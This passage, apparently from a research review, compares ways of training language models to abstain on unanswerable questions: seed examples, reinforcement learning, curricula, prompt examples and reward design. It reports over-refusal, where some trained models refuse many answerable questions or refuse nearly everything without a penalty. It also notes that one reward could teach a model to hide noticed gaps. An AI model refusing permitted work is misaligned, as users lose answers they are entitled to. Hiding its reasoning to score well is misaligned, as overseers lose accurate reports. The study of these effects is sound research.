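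The two sets of results are compatible if the outcome depends on how much the model learns before reinforcement learning begins. Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned on about 46,000 solutions, and their models could then solve many of the training problems. Liu and colleagues had about 5,300 solutions for each set of puzzles, and their best fine-tuned model solved only a third of the answerable GraphLA puzzles. This weak seed did not help much, but a stronger one might, and they did not test ANCHOR after fine-tuning. Limozin and colleagues also leave open whether mixing would help a model that has already been fine-tuned well.

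Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the examples are needed until the end of training. They could have added reference solutions only at first and then switched to ordinary GRPO. If that worked as well as ANCHOR, the advantage would come from combining examples with reinforcement learning, not from supplying them throughout.

### What ANCHOR needs

ANCHOR needs a correct worked solution for every training question. These are very easy to get for puzzles generated by a program, but for other kinds of questions, getting them can be the main obstacle. *MAG* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to use websites, doesn't require them for every task. When a task has stored expert attempts, it adds at most two of them to each group of six. It uses ordinary groups for the other tasks.

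For maths problems with a deleted condition, researchers know that the correct response is "I don't know", but they don't automatically have a derivation that shows why. A stronger model could write one, but someone would have to check it. A bare "I don't know" would be easier to add, though it would teach the model less about how to spot the missing condition.

Gaps in a model's knowledge pose a harder problem, because the questions do have answers. Suppose researchers add the correct answer to every group and use the ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1. If the model's own five replies are two abstentions and three wrong answers, the added answer lowers each abstention's advantage from about +1.22 to about +0.45. If all five replies are abstentions, each has an advantage of about −0.45 once the correct answer is added, so training would discourage the model from admitting that it doesn't know.

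To avoid this, researchers would have to add an abstention instead of the answer whenever a question lies outside the model's knowledge. This would require labels taken from the model, which go out of date as it learns. ANCHOR is therefore much better suited to questions with missing premises than to questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

### Starting with easier puzzles

Curriculum learning avoids the need for worked solutions by starting with problems easy enough for the model to solve sometimes. For GraphLA, Liu and colleagues first trained on puzzles with 5 dishes instead of 15. For GraphLI, they started with 2 to 5 steps instead of 15.

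The curriculum worked better than ANCHOR in four of the six comparisons, including all three on GraphLI. On GraphLA, Qwen-2.5-3B got 94% of all puzzles right with the curriculum and 66% with ANCHOR. Combining the two gave the best overall accuracy in four of the six cases, but on GraphLI, Qwen-2.5-3B did worse with the combination than with the curriculum alone.

The curriculum failed for Qwen-3-0.6B on GraphLA, where the model still abstained on everything. Its success also depended on the starting point. When the easier puzzles had 8 dishes instead of 5, Qwen-2.5-3B never learned them and then failed on the hard ones too. Qwen-3-1.7B succeeded from either starting point and learned faster when it started with 8 dishes. Liu and colleagues regard this sensitivity as the main drawback of a curriculum compared with ANCHOR.

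Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a similar pattern on a task that does not involve abstention. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches, each ten points long. The model never succeeded at the start, and four reinforcement learning methods failed, including two designed to reward progress on individual steps. Liu and colleagues also tried many ways of rewarding individual steps, and none helped.

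When half of the training networks had five branches of five points, the model also learned to solve the large ones. Networks with only two branches, or with branches of only two points, did not help, because the model could solve them with shortcuts that fail on larger networks. Prakash and Buvanesh also found that a mixture of all four kinds of network worked, so they didn't have to pick the right difficulty in advance. A similar mixture might make the curriculum for GraphLA less fragile, though Liu and colleagues trained on the easy and hard puzzles in separate stages.

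### Abstention or difficulty

The GraphLA results mostly reflect the difficulty of the deduction. The models started saying "Unknown" without needing examples. Before training, Qwen-3-1.7B correctly answered "Unknown" on only 0.7% of unanswerable puzzles, so about 3% of groups of five would have contained a correct "Unknown". GRPO alone still raised the rate of correct answers on these puzzles to 100%. Under GRPO alone, the models never found the price in answerable puzzles, but the curriculum fixed this for two of them without worked examples.

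On GraphLI, rarity is even less of a problem, because "No" is one of two possible answers. Groups in which every reply is wrong should also be uncommon, since five independent guesses are all wrong only about 3% of the time. The more likely problem is that a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct deduction, so training often reinforces bad reasoning. This fits Liu and colleagues' measurements during training on GraphLI, where GRPO's updates were large and erratic while ANCHOR's became smaller and steadier. A reference solution helps here because its reasoning is always sound.

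Abstention and deduction are still connected, because to know that a price cannot be determined, a model usually has to search for a path to it and establish that there isn't one. Liu and colleagues' results therefore give a good reason to teach the underlying task, through worked solutions or easier questions, before rewarding abstention heavily. They offer little evidence that a model needs repeated examples of abstaining when it can already solve a fair share of the answerable questions.

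Training on the answerable GraphLA puzzles alone would be a direct test. If GRPO still failed, difficulty would be enough to explain the failure, and the unanswerable half would explain only why the models ended up saying "Unknown" instead of inventing prices. Testing larger models would also be useful, since all three models here have 3 billion parameters or fewer and come from the same family.

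## How often models abstain before any training to do so

Advocates of seeding assume that abstention is almost absent from the starting model, while advocates of reinforcement learning alone assume that it is present but little used. Both can be right about the same model, because "abstaining" can mean noticing that information is missing, saying so in the final answer, or saying so in the exact form that earns the reward.

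Take the blackboard problem without "beginning with 1". A model might remark in its reasoning that the first number is unknown, then assume a list anyway and answer 37. It has noticed the gap without saying so. Another reply might end with "the problem cannot be solved as stated". A person would accept that, but a program that looks for "I don't know" in the answer box would score it as wrong. If a model abstains only after noticing a gap, the starting rate that matters for reinforcement learning is

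$$P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{say} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{right form} \mid \text{say})$$

With invented values of 80%, 50% and 10%, the product is 4%. The remedy depends on which factor is small. A few seed examples, a line in the prompt or a more lenient checker could each solve a problem with the form of the abstention, but a model that doesn't detect the gap has to get better at the task itself.

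### What models say when nobody has trained them to abstain

*AbstentionBench* measures what models say in their final answers. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and covers six reasons to abstain, including unknown answers, false premises and missing context. An example of missing context is a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram that leaves out the dog's weight. For three of the maths and science datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in existing problems.

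A language model judges each reply and counts "I don't know", a request for details, a correction of a false premise or a clear caveat as abstention. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Most models rarely abstained on answerable questions.

The researchers tested 20 models, including several at successive stages of training. The table gives averages over all the datasets.

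| Model before | Further training | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | Instruction training | 44 → 66 | 42 → 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | Instruction training | 49 → 64 | 50 → 74 |
| Tülu 3 8B | RL on maths and instructions | 53 → 51 | 74 → 75 |
| Tülu 3 70B | RL on maths and instructions | 67 → 66 | 79 → 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 66 → 46 | 78 → 81 |
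| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Imitating worked reasoning (s1.1) | 71 → 43 | 75 → 80 |

Even the base models abstained on almost half of the questions that called for it, which supports the view that models can abstain from the start. The base-model figures are less certain than the others because the researchers checked the judge against human labels only on replies from GPT-4o and an instruct version of Llama, and base models' replies are more rambling. The judge was right on 88% of the replies they checked.

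*AbstentionBench* reports that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% on average. That figure matches the average of the last two drops in the table, 20 and 28 percentage points, which is about a third of the models' starting rates. Both models learned to reason by imitating written solutions, without reinforcement learning of their own. A cold start made up only of solved problems could therefore remove some of the abstentions that reinforcement learning would need later. Tülu's reinforcement learning lowered abstention by only a point or two, but longer training on maths can lower it more, as it did in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

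Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, which compared instruct and reasoning versions of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. As a group, the instruct versions were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reasoning versions were worse. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than 83 people who tried a small sample of the questions.

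There is little evidence on current frontier models. GPT-4o and o1 scored 69% and 66% on *AbstentionBench*, but both date from 2024. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites a 2025 index that subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as correct ones. This suggests that they abstained too little, but the scores don't show how often they abstained.

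### Noticing a gap without saying so

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested whether reasoning models recognise gaps in a problem even when they go on to answer it. They gave five open models unanswerable problems from Shi and colleagues' SUM dataset. The prompt told the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if information was missing. Each reply could be up to 10,000 tokens long.

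The last column of the table shows how well a simple classifier could tell answerable from unanswerable problems from the model's internal activity. The value is the chance that the classifier scores a random unanswerable problem above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Abstained (%) | Invented an answer (%) | Never finished (%) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
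| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17 | 28 | 55 | 0.88 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21 | 25 | 54 | 0.91 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37 | 25 | 38 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47 | 17 | 36 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54 | 18 | 28 | 0.94 |

In every model, unfinished replies were more common than invented answers. The models kept restating the problem or trying new approaches, sometimes after noting that information was missing. These replies are useless for reinforcement learning because they contain no final abstention to reward. Training these models to stop may therefore be as important as training them to say "I don't know".

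To test what the models had detected, Liu, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at many points and asked for an immediate answer. The model answered "I don't know" at least once in more than half of the unfinished cases and in a notable share of those where it had gone on to invent an answer. Because a model interrupted many times could say this by luck, the researchers also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The explanations were often correct, but asking for one reveals that something is wrong, which makes the gap easier to find.

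The classifier avoids that hint. The researchers trained it on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems, and its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, exceeding 80% by the end for most models. It might have learned quirks in the way o3-mini rewrites problems, but it worked about as well on UMWP, a set that o3-mini did not produce. The model therefore contains information about whether a problem is answerable, but these results don't show whether it uses that information when choosing a final answer.

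When the classifier's score passed a threshold, the researchers inserted a warning that the problem might lack information and an instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if it did. Without any change to its weights, R1-Distill-Llama-8B then abstained on 61% of unanswerable SUM problems instead of 17%, and its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 62% to 61%. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the same approach on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which already abstained often, its abstention rate stayed at 79%.

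They also found that, on questions that called for abstention, the models first mentioned missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on, often at length. Mentions of doubt are an imperfect sign of noticing, however, because some reasoning models second-guess themselves on almost everything. When the *AbstentionBench* researchers let their judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, it counted more abstentions on questions that called for them, but also more on answerable questions.

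### Rewarding a model for acting on what it notices

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four reasoning models with GRPO and no seed examples. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the prompt told the models to stop and abstain if information was missing. Their reward was

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,c - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence mentions it, the last term is zero.

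Suppose a model mentions the gap in sentence 10. If it stops there and abstains, it earns 1. If it continues to sentence 40, it earns 0.625 for abstaining and 0.125 for inventing an answer. But a model that invents an answer without mentioning the gap earns 0.5. The reward could therefore teach a model either to abstain when it mentions a gap or to stop mentioning gaps. Abstention rose on average, so the models seem mostly to have learned the first.

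Averaged over the three 4-billion-parameter models, a plain reward for correctness raised abstention recall on most *AbstentionBench* categories from 69% to 85%, while the reward with the efficiency term raised it to 77%. The plain reward lowered accuracy on answerable questions in those categories from 72% to 69%, and the efficiency term left it unchanged. With both rewards, the models turned more of their doubts into abstentions without being trained on examples of abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test whether a seed would have helped, and they leave that question for future work.

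### The form that earns the reward

A low starting rate may reflect a strict checker. Jha and colleagues counted every reply to a MATH problem as correct, wrong or "I don't know", so a reply that expressed doubt in other words counted as wrong. Granite's starting rate of 0.03% therefore measures only how often it gave that phrase where the checker looked for it, and Granite may have expressed doubt more often. Its rate was about 220 times as high on the medical questions, where it only had to pick the letter for "I don't know". The questions also differed, so the increase can't all be attributed to the format.

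Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows a similar contrast. It abstained on 66% of the *AbstentionBench* questions that called for abstention. The prompts there didn't invite it to abstain, and the judge accepted any wording. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the prompt invited abstention but required "I don't know" in a box, and the model averaged at most about 20% before training. Some of this gap comes from differences between the problems. The model abstained 91% of the time on one *AbstentionBench* set that deletes the whole setup of school maths problems, and the omissions in SUM's problems are much subtler.

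Rescoring the same starting replies with a lenient judge would distinguish between the two explanations. If the judge found abstentions in 20% of replies and the exact checker found them in 1%, the model would mainly need to learn the phrase the checker accepts. Tsvilodub and colleagues avoided the problem by using a language model to judge abstentions during both training and testing.

### Starting rates and final rates

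The table below lists experiments that used reinforcement learning without seed examples. The rates for Shi and colleagues, Liu, Dhole and colleagues, and Tsvilodub and colleagues cover only unanswerable questions, while the other rates cover all test questions. The start and end rates within a row are therefore more comparable than rates from different rows. A slash separates different runs of the same model, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for a wrong answer when abstaining scores 0.

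| Study and questions | Model | Checkpoint | Prompt permits abstaining | Start (%) | Unanswerable in training (%) | Reward | End (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, three sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Base | Yes | 0–20 | 10 | Binary | 83 |
| Same | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base | Yes | 0–20 | 10 / 30 | Binary | 15 / 90 |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruct | Yes | 0–20 | 10 | Binary | 91 |
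| Same | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruct | Yes | 0–20 | 10 | Binary | 75 |
| Liu, Dhole and colleagues, price puzzles | Qwen-3-1.7B | Instruct | Yes | 1 | 50 | Binary | 100 |
| Same | Qwen-3-0.6B | Instruct | Yes | 17 | 50 | Binary | 100 |
| Same | Qwen-2.5-3B | Instruct | Yes | 19 | 50 | Binary | 100 |
| Jha and colleagues, medical | Granite-3.3-2B | Instruct | Yes | 6.6 | 0 | Ternary, abstention −0.5 / −0.25 / 0 / 0.3 | 0 / 7 / 78 / 100 |
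| Same | Qwen-3-4B | Instruct | Yes | 7.3 | 0 | Same | 0 / 6.5 / 16 / 41 |
| Jha and colleagues, MATH | Granite-3.3-2B | Instruct | Yes | 0.03 | 0 | Ternary, abstention −0.25 | 0 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, medical | Qwen3-1.7B | Instruct, after warm-up | Yes | 6 | 0 | Ternary, λ = 1 / 10 | 46 / 99.6 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, MATH | Qwen3.5-4B | Instruct, after warm-up | Yes | Unknown | 0 | Ternary, λ = 1 / 10 | 6 / 34 |
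| Bottman and Oblomkov, school maths | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instruct | Unknown | 2 | 0 | Ternary, λ = 1.9 / 9.4 | 1–3 / 99 or more |
| Wei and colleagues, facts with web pages | Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | Yes | 7.7 | Unknown | Ternary, abstention 0 | 24 |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct | Yes | 12.6 | Unknown | Same | 32 |
| Wei and colleagues, facts from memory | Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | Yes | 15.4 | Unknown | Same | 45 |
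| Same | Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct | Yes | 21.3 | Unknown | Same | 66 |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues, mixed | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Reasoning | Yes | 79 | 60 | Correctness and efficiency | 83 |

Across these studies, a model's abstention rate before training poorly predicts its rate afterward. Three models began at 6–7% on the same medical dataset and finished anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the reward. The models trained on price puzzles began at 1% to 19%, and all of them ended up abstaining every time.

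With the reward held fixed, every model in Wei and colleagues' four runs finished abstaining at roughly three times its starting rate. These runs look like an exception, but the starting rate need not have caused the final one. The models that abstained most at the start also knew the least. Before training, the models answered 49% of questions correctly in the two runs with web pages, and 40% and 31% in the two from memory. A model with less knowledge has more reason to abstain both before and after training.

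The results for Shi and colleagues' two base models are harder to explain. Both started with low abstention rates, but when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, one learned to abstain and the other didn't. Their starting rates could have differed considerably, since the published range is 0–20%. That range also averages over factual and mathematical questions, while all the training problems were mathematical. After ordinary maths training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still refused 16% of the factual questions but none of the maths problems. If it started with a similar pattern, its average would overstate how often it abstained on the training problems. But it learned to abstain when the share of unanswerable problems rose to 30%, so its starting rate was not too low for reinforcement learning to increase.

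Granite on MATH is the only model in the table whose abstention rate started far below 1%, but its reward did little to favour abstaining. Among runs whose reward clearly favoured abstaining, the lowest known starting rate was 0.7%, for Qwen-3-1.7B on the price puzzles. These runs therefore can't show how low the starting rate can be before reinforcement learning fails to raise it.

Che and colleagues' analysis suggests why the starting rate has so little influence on where training ends. In their simplified model, the drift penalty for moving from a starting abstention rate $a$ to total abstention is

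$$\beta \log\frac{1}{a}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.01$, it comes to about 0.02 points of reward at a starting rate of 20% and 0.08 at 0.03%. If always answering loses more than that per question on average, total abstention scores better than the starting behaviour, however rarely the model abstained at first. The formula says nothing about how long the model takes to get there, which does depend on how often it samples an abstention.

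A researcher deciding whether to seed can measure the starting rate with little compute, provided the measurement uses the training questions, the training prompt and the checker used for the reward. But the sample has to be large. If 1,000 independent replies contain no abstentions, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and ruling out a rate as low as Granite's would take about 10,000 replies.

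## What seed examples teach: when to abstain or how to phrase it

A seed example of abstention pairs a question that lacks information with a reply that declines to answer. It teaches the model when to abstain, how to word the reply, how to explain what is missing and how to reason to that conclusion. A model may learn some of these but not others through reinforcement learning alone. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang and colleagues scored the explanation separately from the decision to abstain. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, separated noticing that information is missing from acting on it.

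### Abstaining without a seed, explaining with one

Liang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. To make 4,600 seed examples, they took questions, about half of them unanswerable, from twelve of *AbstentionBench*'s datasets and had DeepSeek-V3 write reasoning and a reply for each. When a question was unanswerable, the reply had to decline, then name the missing information or ask for it.

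Reinforcement learning then ran for 100 steps on SUM's maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a false refusal −1. On an unanswerable problem, an abstention earned 0.3, or 1 if its explanation was accepted. Valid formatting added 1 on either kind of problem.

The prompt instructed the model to put "I don't know" in a box if the question was unanswerable, and then to ask for the necessary information or explain why it could not answer. The unseeded model therefore had a description of the form of response that the seed examples demonstrated.

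Abstain-Test has about 2,900 questions from eight domains. OpenAI's o4-mini compared each explanation with a reference. The last column below shows the number of correct explanations divided by the number of abstentions on unanswerable questions.

| Training | Answerable: correct (%) | Answerable: false refusals (%) | Unanswerable: abstained (%) | Unanswerable: abstained and explained correctly (%) | Abstentions explained correctly (%) |
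|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| None, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 | 75 |
| Seed only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 | 71 |
| Larger fine-tuning set, no RL | 47.1 | 24.1 | 78.4 | 63.6 | 81 |
| RL alone | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 | 13 |
| Seed, then RL | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 81 |
| Same, no reward for explaining | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 78 |
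| Same, no unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 70 |
| Same, false refusal scores −0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 | 79 |
| Same, false refusal scores 0 | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 | 77 |

Reinforcement learning alone raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 65.1%, and seeding the model first raised it to 68.1%. If about half of the test questions are unanswerable, the three-point gap could be due to chance. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone also refused fewer answerable questions. Before training, the model had abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Even without seed examples, reinforcement learning therefore taught it which questions to abstain on, rather than only making it more cautious.

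The unseeded model gave a correct explanation on only 8.5% of unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for the seeded model. The unseeded model abstained correctly but failed to give the right reason on about seven in eight of these questions.

Liang and colleagues write that without a seed, a weak model has to learn abstention and clarification from sparse rewards, "making them much harder to acquire". Their figures support this for clarification but contradict it for abstention. An appendix gives a narrower reason for the seed that fits the results much better: the checking model is so strict that an unseeded model would rarely earn the larger reward.

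Two features of the study favour the seeded model, though neither is likely to produce a gap of 47 points. The same DeepSeek-V3 procedure generated both the seed examples and the reference explanations, so the seeded model had been trained to imitate explanations like the ones it was graded against. The researchers also chose the fine-tuning checkpoint by its score on the SUM part of the test.

The seed also made the model's answers more accurate. The untrained model got 60% of the answerable questions it attempted right, compared with 61% after reinforcement learning alone, 67% after the seed alone, and 72% after both. The seed also contained DeepSeek-V3's worked reasoning for answerable questions, so this gain may be unrelated to the examples of abstention.

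### Why the phrase came easily

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could already produce the required phrase before any training. It abstained on 82% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions but only 6.4% of Abstain-Test's unanswerable maths problems, so it only had to learn to use the phrase when a maths problem lacked a premise.

The sampling argument for seeding is much stronger for explanations than for abstention alone. The untrained model abstained and explained correctly on 0.8% of the unanswerable maths problems. This study used five replies per question. At the untrained model's rates, about 28% of these groups would contain an abstention and about 4% would contain a correctly explained one.

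Even that overstates how often an explanation earned the reward. Of 174 explanations of SUM problems, o4-mini accepted 153, the stricter model used during training accepted 61, and both accepted 59. If the training model accepted the untrained model's good explanations at the same rate, only 1 or 2% of groups would have contained an explanation that earned the full reward. After the seed, the same estimate is more than half of groups.

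An accepted explanation can stop bare abstention from being reinforced. If a group contains four wrong answers and one bare "I don't know", all validly formatted, the abstention has an advantage of +2, so the model learns to abstain. If the group instead contains two wrong answers, two bare abstentions and one accepted explanation, the explained abstention has an advantage of about +1.86, and each bare one is slightly negative at −0.05. In these examples, bare abstention is reinforced only when the group has no better reply, and the unseeded model almost never produced one. The study's settings list an advantage estimator from Proximal Policy Optimization, so the training may not have compared replies within groups. Either way, the model has to sample an accepted explanation before it can learn from one.

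Longer training might have closed some of the gap, but nobody trained the unseeded model beyond 100 steps. With reinforcement learning alone, the share of abstentions with a correct explanation rose from 6% to 13%, and as the model abstained more often, it had more chances to produce an explanation that earned the full reward.

After seeding, rewarding explanations made little difference. Removing that part of the reward lowered correct explanations from 55.1% to 50.2%. The model learned to explain mostly by imitating the seed examples, and reinforcement learning helped mainly by making it abstain more often.

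Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, found a similar order of learning with a finer scale of rewards. On a problem with a missing premise, their models received 1 for asking the user for the premise, 0.6 for giving a formula with the missing quantity as a variable, 0.3 for abstaining, −0.3 for stating an assumption and answering, and −1 for silently inventing a value. Even though the models had been fine-tuned first, only abstention rose quickly at the start of training, while asking and giving formulas grew more slowly. An unseeded model learned more slowly than the seeded one and had a lower score after the same amount of training. That score covers all these kinds of reply, so it doesn't show that the unseeded model was slower to abstain.

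### Better explanations, more false refusals

The reward itself may explain why the seeded model refused more answerable questions. Suppose the model thinks a question is unanswerable with probability $u$, and would answer it correctly with probability $p$ if it is answerable. Let $R$ be the average reward for a justified abstention, between 0.3 and 1 depending on how often the checking model accepts the explanation. Abstaining has the higher expected reward when

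$$uR-(1-u) > (1-u)\,p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad u > \frac{1+p}{1+p+R}$$

With $p = 0.5$, a model whose explanations always fail should abstain only when it is more than 83% sure that the question is unanswerable. If its explanations always pass, the threshold drops to 60%. A model that explains well therefore has reason to abstain when it is less sure, and some of those questions will be answerable.

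The results go in the predicted direction. Reinforcement learning lowered false refusals from 18.8% to 12.5% without the seed and raised them from 17.3% to 20.4% with it. The reward alone can't explain these results, because reinforcement learning used only maths problems and the false refusals were mostly on other kinds of questions. The seeded model refused 0.4% of answerable maths problems, 39% of world-knowledge questions and 50% of fact-checking questions. The untrained model had already refused 47% of the fact-checking questions, but only 21.5% of the world-knowledge ones.

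The penalty for false refusals affected abstention far more than the seed did. Without the penalty, the seeded model abstained on 82.4% of unanswerable questions and 36.2% of answerable ones. On the project's web page, which describes an earlier version of the work, Liang and colleagues report that refusals reached nearly 100% early in training before they added the penalty.

### Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning

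Fine-tuning on the seed examples alone brought abstention on unanswerable questions to 51.9%. Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on a larger set that included DeepSeek-V3's replies to the reinforcement learning problems, for as many steps as the reinforcement learning had taken. This model abstained on 78.4% of unanswerable questions and gave correct explanations on 63.6%. Both figures are higher than the full method's, so imitation can teach a model when to abstain as well as how to phrase it, given enough examples.

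On answerable questions, however, the model trained on the larger set got 47.1% right, slightly fewer than the untrained model, while the full method got 57.2%. Reinforcement learning helped here mainly by preserving and improving the model's ability to answer. It also needed no worked solutions from a stronger model, though it did need reference explanations for the checking model.

Removing the unanswerable questions from training reduced abstention to 4.4%, but 70% of those abstentions came with a correct explanation, almost the same share as after the seed alone. This suggests that the researchers removed the questions only from reinforcement learning and left abstentions in the seed, since a model that had never seen an explained abstention would probably have explained its own as rarely as the unseeded model did. The model kept explaining its abstentions as the seed had taught it, even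 after it had mostly stopped abstaining.

Tong and colleagues saw the same kind of loss. After reinforcement learning on answerable problems only, their fine-tuned Qwen3-8B fell from 22.8 to 8.7 on a benchmark of problems with missing premises, and Qwen3-14B fell from 29.2 to 5.3. Training that rewarded "I don't know" on unanswerable problems raised the scores to 48.7 and 49.4. Their own graded reward raised them to 51.7 and 57.2, so most of the improvement came from rewarding abstention at all.

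### A worked example in the prompt

A few examples in the prompt can affect a model's replies in much the same way as seed examples, without changing its weights. Liang and colleagues put five examples before each question, four answerable and one not, and did no training. The 3-billion-parameter model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 59.2%, while its false refusals rose by only 4 points. The model could probably already detect many missing premises, and the example of abstaining probably showed it that a maths problem in this setting might have no answer. A single example can't have taught it much about detecting missing premises.

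The effect on explanations was just as large, and in one larger model it appeared almost by itself:

| Model | Abstained, plain prompt (%) | Abstained, with examples (%) | Abstentions explained correctly, plain prompt (%) | Abstentions explained correctly, with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.4 | 59.2 | 6 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47.2 | 45.9 | 5 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 56.9 | 66.2 | 54 | 91 |

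The 7-billion-parameter model abstained about as often with the examples as without them, but with them it began to explain itself correctly. It was already capable of this, although it gave a usable explanation only 5% of the time when the plain prompt asked for one. On the project's web page, Liang and colleagues describe good clarifications as a significant challenge for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model. The later results suggest that the challenge was largely getting the model to write one.

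Liang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a stronger and more stable improvement than prompt examples. For the 4,600-example seed, this is true only of answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, the prompt examples produced more abstentions and more correct explanations than the seed did.

Prompt examples could therefore replace a seed at the start of reinforcement learning. At the rates in the table, 99% of groups of five replies from the 3-billion-parameter model would contain an abstention, and about 95% would contain one that o4-mini would judge correctly explained. A researcher could keep the examples in the prompt throughout training, or remove them once abstention is common. Removing them might lose some of the benefit, as happened when Zhang, Jin and colleagues withdrew an instruction to refuse partway through their unlearning experiment. A researcher could also make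 a seed from the model's own replies by sampling them with the examples in the prompt, keeping the good ones and fine-tuning on them without the examples.

None of these studies tried reinforcement learning from a prompt that contained an example of abstaining. This would be an especially easy test to run in a case like Granite on MATH, where the model almost never abstained under a prompt that only permitted it.

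### Ruling on answerability before solving

Gu and colleagues studied reasoning models that notice missing information but answer anyway, a failure they call the detection-to-abstention gap. A language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the missing information, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on about 96% of 300 replies. Dividing the abstention rate by the rate of noticing gives how often a model abstains once it notices that information is missing. This assumes that a model never abstains without noticing, and people who checked 200 abstentions found no exceptions.

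Judge-Then-Solve requires the model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself, and the question is how many slices remain. The model first lists the given information, checks whether anything is missing, and gives a one-word verdict. The number of slices in the pizza is missing, so the verdict is "unanswerable", and the model must stop reasoning at once and decline to answer. If the verdict is "answerable", the model solves the problem.

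GPT-5.2 wrote 1,091 seed examples in this format, covering both answerable and unanswerable questions. It was given labels showing which questions were answerable, so the examples show correct verdicts but not how a model should reach one when in doubt. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also used a system prompt that described the format.

The reward had four parts: 1 for a valid format, 1 for a final reply consistent with the verdict, up to 1 for the right outcome, and between −0.1 and 0.1 for length. A false refusal lost 1 point. The length reward applied only to failures, favouring shorter replies when the model should have abstained and didn't, and longer ones when it failed to solve an answerable problem.

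Gu and colleagues' training judge counted a formula with variables as an answer, so their reward treated it as a failure to abstain. For example, the reply that $5n/12 - 2$ slices remain from a pizza of $n$ slices is more useful than a refusal, and it would earn 0.6 under Tong and colleagues' reward. The form of a seed example depends on what the researchers want from a reply as well as on what is honest.

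### What each part of Judge-Then-Solve contributed

Gu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, mostly on maths, and tested them on maths, history, science and medical questions. In the table below, the columns for unanswerable questions give the percentage on which the model noticed the gap, followed by the percentage on which it abstained. The other columns give false refusals. A dash means they published no figure.

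| Training | DeepSeek: noticed / abstained | DeepSeek: false refusals | Qwen: noticed / abstained | Qwen: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 / 18.6 | 0 | 52.9 / 21.1 | 0 |
| None, instruction to check first | 56.5 / 52.7 | 0.4 | 72.8 / 65.8 | 1.2 |
| RL alone | 64.7 / 52.7 | 0.6 | 69.4 / 63.6 | 1.0 |
| RL alone, length reward | – | 1.2 | – | 0.8 |
| Seed without verdicts, then RL, length reward | 67.9 / 61.1 | 2.3 | 78.0 / 69.2 | 1.6 |
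| Seed with verdicts, no RL | – | 11.1 | – | 23.2 |
| Seed with verdicts, then RL | 80.5 / 79.7 | 5.9 | 70.3 / 67.7 | 4.1 |
| Same, length reward (full method) | 88.7 / 88.5 | 7.6 | 72.9 / 72.4 | 5.3 |

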